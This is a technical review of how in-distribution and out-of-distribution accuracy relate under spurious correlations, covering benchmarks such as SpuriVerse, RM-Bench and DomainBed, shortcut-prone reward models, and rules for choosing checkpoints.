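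The rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was +0.68 for CelebA and +0.27 for UrbanCars, so neither was inverse. But ImageNet accuracy poorly predicts worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, where two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2% and 86.4%.

Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The table gives the average change in percentage points from a smaller model to a larger one.

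| Measure | Average change | Comparisons with a rise | Comparisons with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.6 | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | −0.6 | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | −4.2 | 12 | 13 |

Larger models were almost always more accurate on ImageNet, but their UrbanCars accuracy rose about as often as it fell. This is evidence that size affects robustness inconsistently, and only weak evidence of a trade-off. The comparisons also overlap, since three sizes of one model supply three pairs, and ImageNet is an imperfect substitute for ID data because these models were trained on 24 different collections of images and captions.

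### Collecting the mistakes of a strong model

UrbanCars tests two spurious features that its designers chose in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead looked for spurious features behind the mistakes of a strong model. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
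2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In one example, an umbrella suggests rain although the picture shows sunlight.
3. For each accepted case, they generated ten images with the spurious feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same.
4. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

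The benchmark contains 124 original images, called anchors, and 1,240 generated images, called the spurious groups, that have the spurious feature. For comparison, Yang and colleagues drew 1,240 ordinary questions at random from the same sources.

Fifteen models that answer questions about images scored between 64% and 85% on the ordinary questions and between 23% and 51% on the spurious groups. No model scored above 37.9% on the anchors, where random guessing would score 40.7%. These scores are low partly because the anchors include only questions that GPT-4o had already answered incorrectly.

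Across the 15 models, accuracy on the ordinary questions correlates at about +0.79 with accuracy on the spurious groups, but only at about +0.17 with accuracy on the anchors (+0.35 without GPT-4o). Models that do better on the ordinary questions therefore tend to do better on the misleading images too, clearly on the generated ones and less clearly on the originals.

### Fine-tuning on misleading images

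To see what happens within one model, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on sets in which the share of spurious examples ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Ordinary questions filled the rest of each set, so the amount of training data stayed the same. The test images contained types of spurious correlation that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

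As the share rose, both models became more accurate on the anchors and the spurious groups but less accurate on the ordinary questions. A related comparison gives exact figures for similar training sets. Its mixed set combines all the ordinary and spurious training examples, so it is twice as large as either set alone.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, ordinary | Llama, spurious | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, spurious |
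|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 39.2% | 81.2% | 41.9% |
| Ordinary questions | 71.2% | 51.4% | 79.8% | 38.2% |
| Mixed | 64.7% | 68.9% | 74.5% | 64.6% |
| Spurious groups | 56.8% | 79.1% | 67.2% | 75.6% |

Here the ordinary questions serve as ID data and the spurious groups as OOD data. Compared with no fine-tuning, training on the spurious groups lowered Llama's score on the ordinary questions by 16.6 points and raised its score on the spurious groups by 39.9. Qwen lost 14.0 points and gained 33.7. Across the versions of each model in the table, the OOD score therefore tends to fall as the ID score rises, whereas across the 15 separate models the two tend to rise together.

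Yang and colleagues suggest that some of models' normal performance comes from shortcuts. This is plausible, since umbrellas often do indicate rain. But the feature in a spurious example always suggests a wrong answer, so a model could also learn to reject the answer that the most prominent feature suggests. That rule would fail on ordinary questions, where that answer is often right.

After fine-tuning, it is also less clear which test set is in-distribution. Fine-tuning only on the spurious groups uses only generated images, so the ordinary questions become the less familiar data. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from this change in the images. Fine-tuning on the images without the spurious feature, which Yang and colleagues had already generated, would help separate this effect from that of the spurious feature.

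Two other results suggest that the loss is avoidable, at least for smaller gains. Fine-tuning Qwen on the anchors raised its accuracy on unseen anchors from 35.2% to 45.6% and left its accuracy on ordinary questions at about 81%, although the same training lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions by 7 points. A prompt that warned models about spurious features raised accuracy on the spurious groups by 15 to 23 points for GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, and changed their accuracy on ordinary questions by less than 2 points.

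### Judging answers about an image without looking at it

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer. Developers use these scores to train other models or to choose the best of several answers. To train a reward model, they collect pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. If the scores are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the reward model's predicted probability that A is the better answer is

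$$P(A \text{ better than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Training raises this probability for the answers marked as better. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing would give 50%.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images. They trained one model on each of three datasets and tested each model on all three, which gave three ID results and six OOD results. They also trained versions that received the question and the answers but no image.

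| Training data | Source of the preferences | ID, with images | ID, text only | Average OOD, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V rated the answers | 87.1% | 85.4% | 79.3% |
| POVID | False details added to correct answers | 100.0% | 99.5% | 53.9% |
| RLHF-V | People corrected faulty answers | 87.0% | 85.5% | 71.3% |

Removing the images lowered ID accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, so the wording alone predicted the preferred answer almost as well as the wording and image together. In POVID, for example, the false details often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could reject an answer for containing irrelevant description. The text-only models did poorly on the other datasets. The standard models relied on similar cues. They were on average 39.5 points less accurate on OOD pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right.

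The POVID model has the highest ID accuracy and the lowest OOD accuracy, but this does not establish an inverse correlation because the three models' ID accuracies come from different test sets and are not comparable.

The correction gives better evidence. Li and colleagues trained a text-only model alongside the full model and used its errors to weight the training pairs. If $L_{\text{text}}$ and $L_{\text{full}}$ are the two models' losses on a pair, the weight is

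$$\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{full}}}.$$

If the full model's loss on a pair is 0.3, the pair gets a weight of 0.25 when the text-only model's loss is 0.1, and 0.75 when it is 0.9. The full model therefore learns more from pairs that are hard to judge from the text alone.

This raised average accuracy over the six OOD settings from 68.1% to 78.5%, while average ID accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Two of the test sets have just 400 questions, so part of that small drop could be due to chance. The corrected model was also better at choosing answers. On the MM-Vet benchmark, the score was 43.4 without any selection, 39.9 when the standard RLHF-V model chose the best of 64 answers, and 44.5 when the corrected model chose.

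### When longer answers look better

Reward models for text have a similar problem with style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy pairs, the same style as the incorrect answer in the Normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in the Hard pairs.

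For the 20 best models in their results, which were developed separately, Easy and Hard accuracy have a correlation of about −0.82. The selection of models exaggerates this inverse correlation. Liu and colleagues listed the models with the highest average over the three kinds of pair, so a model with low Easy accuracy could make the list only if it did well on the other two. Without one model that scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, the correlation is about −0.68. Normal and Hard accuracy have a correlation of about +0.27.

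None of these pairs are strictly in-distribution, but the Easy pairs match one tendency of the training data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier work in which the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in public datasets. They estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected a reward model's losses on RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model.

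| Pairs | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |

Suppose that style favours the correct answer in 60% of pairs and the incorrect answer in the other 40%. The original model would then score 69.5% and the retrained model 66.8%. If the proportions were reversed, the original would score 60.5% and the retrained model 63.4%, so the retrained model would rank higher.

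Wang and colleagues deliberately aimed for higher loss on the Easy pairs and lower loss on the Hard ones, so the result does not show that accuracy on Easy pairs has to fall for accuracy on Hard pairs to rise. With a more detailed target, Easy accuracy fell by only 5.6 points, while Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 and Normal accuracy rose slightly. However, accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 under the first target.

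Length is not always a spurious feature. Some RM-Bench prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response is a full answer, and the incorrect one is a refusal, which is usually shorter. On these prompts, the first target reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 75.4% even when the styles matched.

### Do OOD tests reveal shortcuts in question answering?

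Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, compared ten language models trained on SQuAD, a dataset where each answer is a passage from the accompanying text. They tested five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they split the SQuAD validation questions by whether the shortcut could solve them, and measured how much accuracy dropped on the questions it could not solve.

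They then ranked the models by average reliance on shortcuts, from least to most, and compared this ranking with the rankings by accuracy on SQuAD and five OOD datasets. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order.

| Test set | Agreement with the shortcut ranking ($\tau$) |
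|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

A value of 0.70 means about 85% of pairs are in the same order, while 0.09 means about 55%, close to chance. ID accuracy was therefore a better guide to shortcut reliance than two of the five OOD datasets. The T5 model scored highest on NaturalQuestions, but its accuracy fell by an average of 4.65% when shortcuts did not work, compared with 3.61% for an ELECTRA model that tied for the highest score on SQuAD.

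Models with higher ID accuracy tended to rely less on the shortcuts and to score higher OOD, which runs against an inverse correlation. The correlation between SQuAD accuracy and average accuracy on the five OOD datasets was about +0.87. But the comparison covers only ten models, and the difference between 0.70 and 0.81 comes from just two or three of the 45 model pairs. The ID ranking also has an advantage because the researchers measured shortcut reliance on the same SQuAD questions.

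Some OOD datasets may fail to reveal these shortcuts because the shortcuts still work there, as chest tubes do at a second hospital. Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on each OOD dataset, and all of these models relied on some of the same shortcuts as the SQuAD model. But shared shortcuts are not a full explanation, because TriviaQA was the best test for detecting them even though the model trained on it relied on them almost five times as much as the SQuAD model did.

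No 2026 study appears to have plotted ID against OOD accuracy across a large population of language models under a known spurious feature. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment with a planted spurious feature in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern, then tested the models on facts that used another area's pattern.

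| Model size (parameters) | Usual sentence pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The order of the three models is reversed, but their scores on the usual pattern differ by at most 0.02, and a random ordering of three models would be a complete reversal one time in six. Researchers could test for both a correlation across models and a trade-off within each one by fine-tuning many language models on the same planted pattern and saving checkpoints throughout.

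## Choosing a checkpoint by in-distribution validation

A training run can save hundreds of checkpoints, but a developer usually deploys only one. ID validation is the standard way to choose the checkpoint, the hyperparameters and the training method. When ID and OOD accuracy are inversely correlated, it can lead to the wrong choice for any of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ID validation with two other selection rules in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, the paper that introduced the DomainBed suite.

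### Three selection rules

Each of DomainBed's seven datasets consists of several domains. One domain at a time serves as the test domain, and models train on the rest. For every method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and chose among them by three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside 20% of each training domain, pools these examples and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This is ID validation.
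- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** holds out each training domain in turn, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the one held out. It picks the hyperparameters with the highest average accuracy and uses them to train a final model on all the training domains.
- **Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, picks the model with the highest accuracy on a validation set from the test domain.

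Training-domain validation assumes that training and test examples have similar distributions. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that the training and test domains come from the same distribution over domains. Oracle selection needs labelled data from the test domain, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods. They limited oracle selection to 20 queries per method, one for the last checkpoint of each run, because with unlimited access a researcher could train on the test domain.

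Some earlier researchers did not explain how they chose their hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this choice is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, since any model parameter could be treated as a hyperparameter. Like any learning problem, it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, because its users have to supply that assumption themselves.

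### One method, two very different scores

The Colored MNIST results show how much the rule matters. The table compares ERM with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which is meant to discourage the use of colour in this task. Each column gives accuracy on one test domain, named by how often colour agrees with the label in that domain.

| Selection rule | ERM, 90% | IRM, 90% | ERM, 80% | IRM, 80% | ERM, 10% | IRM, 10% |
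|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 72.7% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 46.0% | 49.3% | 46.6% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 72.3% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 72.8% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

In the last two columns, colour is reliable in both training domains and reversed in the test domain. Under ID validation, IRM scores 10.1%, the same as a model that always predicts from colour. Under oracle selection, it scores 65.2%, close to the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported. The search therefore produced a good IRM model, but ID validation did not select it.

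Leave-one-domain-out validation does no better here, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both held-out domains. Holding out either domain therefore does not reveal the risk of relying on colour.

In the other columns, the reversed domain is part of the training data, so colour agrees with the label on only 45% or 50% of the pooled images, and ERM learns to use shape. Leave-one-domain-out validation still fails, because holding out one of two domains leaves a single domain in which colour is highly informative. If the two domains have 80% and 10% agreement, a model trained on either one learns a colour rule that averages 15% accuracy on the other, while a model that has learned nothing scores 50%. Leave-one-domain-out validation therefore favours hyperparameters that prevent learning, which probably explains the scores of 46% to 50%. It is also an unfair test of IRM,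 which needs at least two training domains to compare.

### From early stopping to the comparison of methods

A developer may use ID validation to decide when to stop a run, to set hyperparameters and to compare methods. The formulas for the coloured digits show how errors from these choices build up. Suppose that reliance on colour, $w$, grows during training and that a penalty like IRM's slows this growth. The values of $w$ in the table are invented, and the accuracies are calculated as $75 + 10w$ for ID and $75 - 65w$ for OOD.

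| Training | Checkpoint | $w$ | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Early | 0.5 | 80% | 42.5% |
| ERM | Late | 0.9 | 84% | 16.5% |
| Weak penalty | Early | 0.4 | 79% | 49.0% |
| Weak penalty | Late | 0.8 | 83% | 23.0% |
| Strong penalty | Early | 0.1 | 76% | 68.5% |
| Strong penalty | Late | 0.2 | 77% | 62.0% |

Early stopping by ID accuracy keeps the late checkpoint of every run. The hyperparameter search then selects the weak penalty, with 83% ID accuracy, over the strong one, with 77%. In the final comparison, the penalty method has lower ID accuracy than ERM and beats it by only 6.5 points OOD, although the method could have reached 68.5% OOD accuracy. If the search had included even weaker penalties, ID validation would have selected one that barely changes the model, and the method would have looked useless. The scores of 10.0% and 10.1% in DomainBed fit this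 pattern, and Teney and colleagues' objection to *Back-to-Bones* is based on the same pattern.

The clearest evidence about early stopping on real data comes from the epoch-by-epoch plots for Waterbirds and the arXiv titles. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports an extreme case in which ID accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on other data. The researchers trained a network on tumour images from two hospitals, where the hospital almost perfectly predicted the label, and kept the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. That checkpoint scored 99.0% on the validation images but 55.3% on a balanced test set and 9.2% on the worst group. They did not report results for the other epochs, so it is unclear whether a better checkpoint existed.

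*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) re-examined six hyperparameter searches in which the researchers had selected by ID validation and recorded OOD scores without using them. In five of the six, the chosen setting was not the best on at least one OOD test set. In one search, ID performance rose steadily with the size of the trainable add-on to the model, while OOD performance did not. But some mismatch would also occur by chance if several settings performed about equally well. The paper concludes only that the optimum differs between test sets, and does not claim that selecting by ID validation causes a measurable loss.

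*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) found a more systematic mismatch on one dataset, Hydrophobic Core, where the models that did best in deployment typically had about twice the learning rate and four times the network width of those selected by validation. Choosing the smallest model beat validation on this dataset, even though wider models were better, because the smallest model's other settings happened to suit the new data. The paper's molecular datasets showed no comparable mismatch, so a developer could not rely on choosing the smallest model elsewhere.

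### Two worlds with the same training data

More ID data would not solve the problem. Suppose colour continues to agree with the label 85% of the time after deployment in one case, but agreement drops to 10% in another. If the training and validation images are identical in both cases, a developer has the same evidence for choosing between the late ERM checkpoint and the late checkpoint with the strong penalty.

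| Checkpoint | Colour stays reliable | Colour reverses |
|---|---|---|
| ERM ($w = 0.9$) | 84% | 16.5% |
| Strong penalty ($w = 0.2$) | 77% | 62% |

The ERM checkpoint is better in the first world and worse in the second. The training distribution is the same in both worlds, so any rule that uses only that distribution selects the same checkpoint in both and is wrong in one of them. Extra validation images only make the estimates of 84% and 77% more precise.

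The developer therefore needs a belief about the shift. Choosing the ERM checkpoint costs 45.5 points if colour reverses, and choosing the other costs 7 points if it does not. If $q$ is the probability of a reversal, the strong penalty gives higher expected accuracy when

$$45.5\,q > 7\,(1 - q),$$

or when $q$ is above about 13%. A fairly small risk of reversal is enough to justify giving up some ID accuracy, but the validation set cannot supply the value of $q$.

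Colour's reliability differs between the training domains, which is a warning, but concluding that its correlation with the label will reverse at test time is still an assumption. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable, including ERM's assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

### Labelled examples from the target

The most direct remedy is to label some data from the place where the model will be used. With 20 labelled images, the 45.5-point difference between the two checkpoints after a reversal is more than three times its standard error, if their errors are independent, so 20 images would be enough to detect a reversal like the one in Colored MNIST. Detecting a small decline like the one on the tumour slides takes far more data. For two checkpoints with about 90% accuracy, a 2-point difference reaches two standard errors only with about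 1,800 images, again assuming independent errors.

Reusing the sample to compare checkpoints can also favor one that simply suits those particular images. In a benchmark, it gives the researcher information about the test domain that they aren't supposed to have. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured this leak as the accuracy gained by choosing on the test domain instead of on ID data. The average gain was 1.26 points on three domains of the NICO++ dataset, but it fell to 0.72 points when a single choice had to serve three test domains at once. They recommend testing each trained model on several domains, since tuning it to all of them is harder than tuning it to one.

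The same gain is legitimate for a developer who has target labels and wants the best model for that target, as long as the developer keeps a separate labelled sample for the final measurement.

### Validation by worst group

A developer who knows which feature is spurious can choose a checkpoint using labels for that feature instead of data from the target. Sagawa and colleagues did this for Waterbirds, choosing checkpoints by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This requires a group label for each validation image and enough images in the rare groups.

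Many of the experiments in the *Reproducibility study* had only two validation images in each rare group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If 20 models each have an independent 50% chance of classifying each image correctly, the probability that at least one of them gets both right is 99.7%. In one experiment on the celebrity portraits, the researchers had to choose the layer at which to correct a network. Average accuracy over groups was highest at layer 1 on the validation set but at layer 6 on the test set, so choosing by this average on the validation set led to a worse model.

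With larger groups, the rule can work with few labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with about 60 group-labelled examples, compared with 90.9% for the full set of 599. Adding 30% noise to the class labels of the full set lowered accuracy to 82.5%. The method also uses these examples in training, so the figures do not measure the effect of selection alone. It does not need group labels if the validation data resemble the test data, but then the developer already has something close to a labelled OOD set.

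Some methods find misleading training examples without group labels by looking for those a model gets wrong early in training. The best epoch for this varies, however, and choosing it still requires group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids this choice by slightly altering each training image after training has finished. Predictions change more often for images that contradict the spurious feature, because the model has memorized them individually. Rebalancing the data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

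### Holding out training domains

Leave-one-domain-out validation needs no target data, only several labelled training domains. It seems closer to deployment than ID validation, but it helps only if the differences between training domains resemble the shift to come. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a version designed to keep the strengths of both rules:

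1. Train models with 64 hyperparameter settings and keep the 16 with the best ID validation accuracy.
2. Hold out each training domain in turn and measure the accuracy of these settings on it.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation across the held-out domains.

Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets, then tested it unchanged on two others, the Terra Incognita camera traps and the SVIRO car interiors. Over their 14 test domains, it beat ID validation by an average of 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five domains and worse on nine. The rule was meant to improve scores on the held-out training domains, and all 14 settings it chose did score better there than ID validation's choices, but the improvement rarely carried over to the test domain.

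One possible reason is that each trial model trains on one fewer domain than the final model, so the best settings for the two can differ. Another is that subtracting the standard deviation makes the score sensitive to noise. Zaveri's experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only one type of network and short training runs.

### Combining several measures

A developer can also score checkpoints on more than one measure. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) first keeps the checkpoints within 0.5 points of the best accuracy on held-out training domains, then ranks them by how well their confidence matches their accuracy. This improved the match on the test domain but changed accuracy by only −0.06 points. Such a narrow margin would exclude any checkpoint that is more robust but several points less accurate in validation.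 In the coloured-digit example, ID validation with the same margin would leave only the late ERM checkpoint.

*Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) combines two measures that pull in opposite directions. Its models learn from so few labelled images that none are left for validation, so the researchers retrieve related images from elsewhere as OOD data. During fine-tuning, accuracy rises on the training images and falls on the retrieved ones. Training accuracy alone selects the last epoch, and accuracy on the retrieved images alone selects the first. The best checkpoints came from epochs 3 to 7. The proposed score is the harmonic mean of the gain on the training images and the accuracy preserved on the retrieved ones:

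$$\frac{2 \cdot \text{gain} \cdot \text{preservation}}{\text{gain} + \text{preservation}}.$$

It is high only when both are high. The retrieved images still have to resemble the later data in the relevant way. If they contained the same spurious feature as the training images, a checkpoint could stay accurate on them by using that feature.

### Quantile risk minimization

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat the problem as one of probability. They assume that training and test domains are random draws from the same distribution over domains. A model's risk, or average loss, then has its own distribution across domains, with cumulative distribution function $F_f$ for model $f$. Quantile risk minimization looks for the model that minimizes

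$$F_f^{-1}(\alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the quantile is the level that risk stays below in 90% of domains. A value of 0.5 gives the risk in the median domain, and values near 1 approach the worst case. By setting $\alpha$, a developer can choose how cautious to be before seeing any target data.

The true distribution is unknown, so the method estimates it from the risks in the training domains. If the estimate is a normal distribution, the quantity to minimize is

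$$\text{mean} + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha) \cdot \text{standard deviation}.$$

On the coloured digits, a model that follows colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training domains, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. A model that follows shape has an error rate of 25% in both. If the risk is the error rate, the colour model is preferred at $\alpha = 0.5$ (15% against 25%) and the shape model at $\alpha = 0.95$ (25% against 26.6%). The preference switches at $\alpha \approx 0.92$.

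In their experiments, the method reached 71.4% on the reversed domain when training started from an ERM model, but only 53.4% from a random start. IRM reached 69.7%, ERM reached 27.9%, and a network trained on greyscale digits reached 72.1%. On camera-trap images with 243 training cameras, setting $\alpha$ to 0.9 lowered the 90th percentile of the loss at new cameras from 2.73 to 1.81 and the average loss from 1.31 to 0.98.

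A quantile can be estimated precisely only with many training domains. With two, $\alpha$ still controls caution but no longer corresponds to a reliable probability. The method also depends on the spurious feature varying between those domains. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both, the standard deviation would be zero and the colour model would be selected at every $\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha$ by ID validation would also lead back to the colour model, because it has higher pooled ID accuracy. Eastwood and colleagues note more generally that no method can guarantee worst-case performance over all possible domains without restricting how those domains may differ.

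### Estimates from unlabelled data

Unlabelled data from the target are often easy to collect, and many methods estimate accuracy from them. One sets a confidence threshold and takes the share of OOD examples above it as the predicted accuracy. Another bases its estimate on how often different models agree. Yu, Li and colleagues, in *ODP-Bench* (2025), tested ten such estimators with 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the estimates and the models' true accuracies, and called an estimator effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

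| OOD data | Confidence threshold | Model agreement | Effective estimators, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial corruptions) | +0.95 | +0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | +0.97 | +0.93 | 9 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | +0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | +0.37 | +0.42 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | +0.22 | +0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | +0.39 | +0.16 | 0 |
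| CheXpert (chest X-rays), worst group | +0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The estimators work well on artificial corruptions and poorly on many natural shifts. They do worst on the three datasets where a spurious feature defines the groups. Yu, Li and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. For example, models trained on CelebA often classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so an estimator that relies on confidence counts these errors as correct answers. The researchers also tested a dataset of pictures in four styles, which they grouped by class, without a strong spurious correlation. Five of the estimators worked much better on it. This supports their explanation, though the images differed between the tests as well as the groups.

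A developer also cannot tell in advance which estimator to trust. One estimator, which measures how well a model separates the classes, had a correlation of +0.78 on CheXpert but −0.85 on the CivilComments dataset.

The two-worlds argument also applies to unlabelled data. In Colored MNIST, shape and colour indicate the same label on 67.5% of training images but only 30% of images from the reversed domain. A developer could notice this change without labels, but the images would look the same if colour had stayed 85% reliable and shape's accuracy had dropped to about 21%. The developer can therefore use unlabelled data to detect that the relation between the two features has changed, but not to determine which feature to trust.

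### The case for ID validation

ID validation needs no target data, group labels or list of suspected features. It also keeps the test set untouched, so the final score is a fair estimate. The validation set is usually large and closely matches the training data, which makes the choice less sensitive to noise than one based on a few rare examples.

Choosing by ID validation also works well where ID and OOD accuracy rise together. Across the 64 settings in Zaveri's experiments, the rank correlation between ID validation accuracy and accuracy on the test domain averaged 0.81 on the VLCS photographs and 0.94 on Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles. The setting chosen by ID validation averaged 0.94 points below the best of the 64, while the setting with the best average on held-out training domains averaged 2.06 points below.

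DomainBed's results are similar once Colored MNIST is excluded. Averaged over the other six datasets, ERM scored 69.5% with ID validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 70.7% with oracle selection. Most of the drop under leave-one-domain-out validation in the published average therefore comes from Colored MNIST. The gap was larger on one of the six, the Terra Incognita camera-trap dataset, where oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%.

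Validating on OOD data can select slightly worse models than validating on ID data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes. Models chosen by ID validation were on average 9.26 accuracy points below the oracle's choice, and models chosen by validation on one held-out combination were 9.97 points below it.

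These results justify using ID validation by default for shifts like those in these benchmarks, most of which were not designed to reverse a spurious feature. A developer who suspects such a feature can keep several checkpoints with different ID accuracies instead of only the best one. Storing them takes few resources, and the first few dozen labelled examples from the target can then show whether the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy does far worse there.
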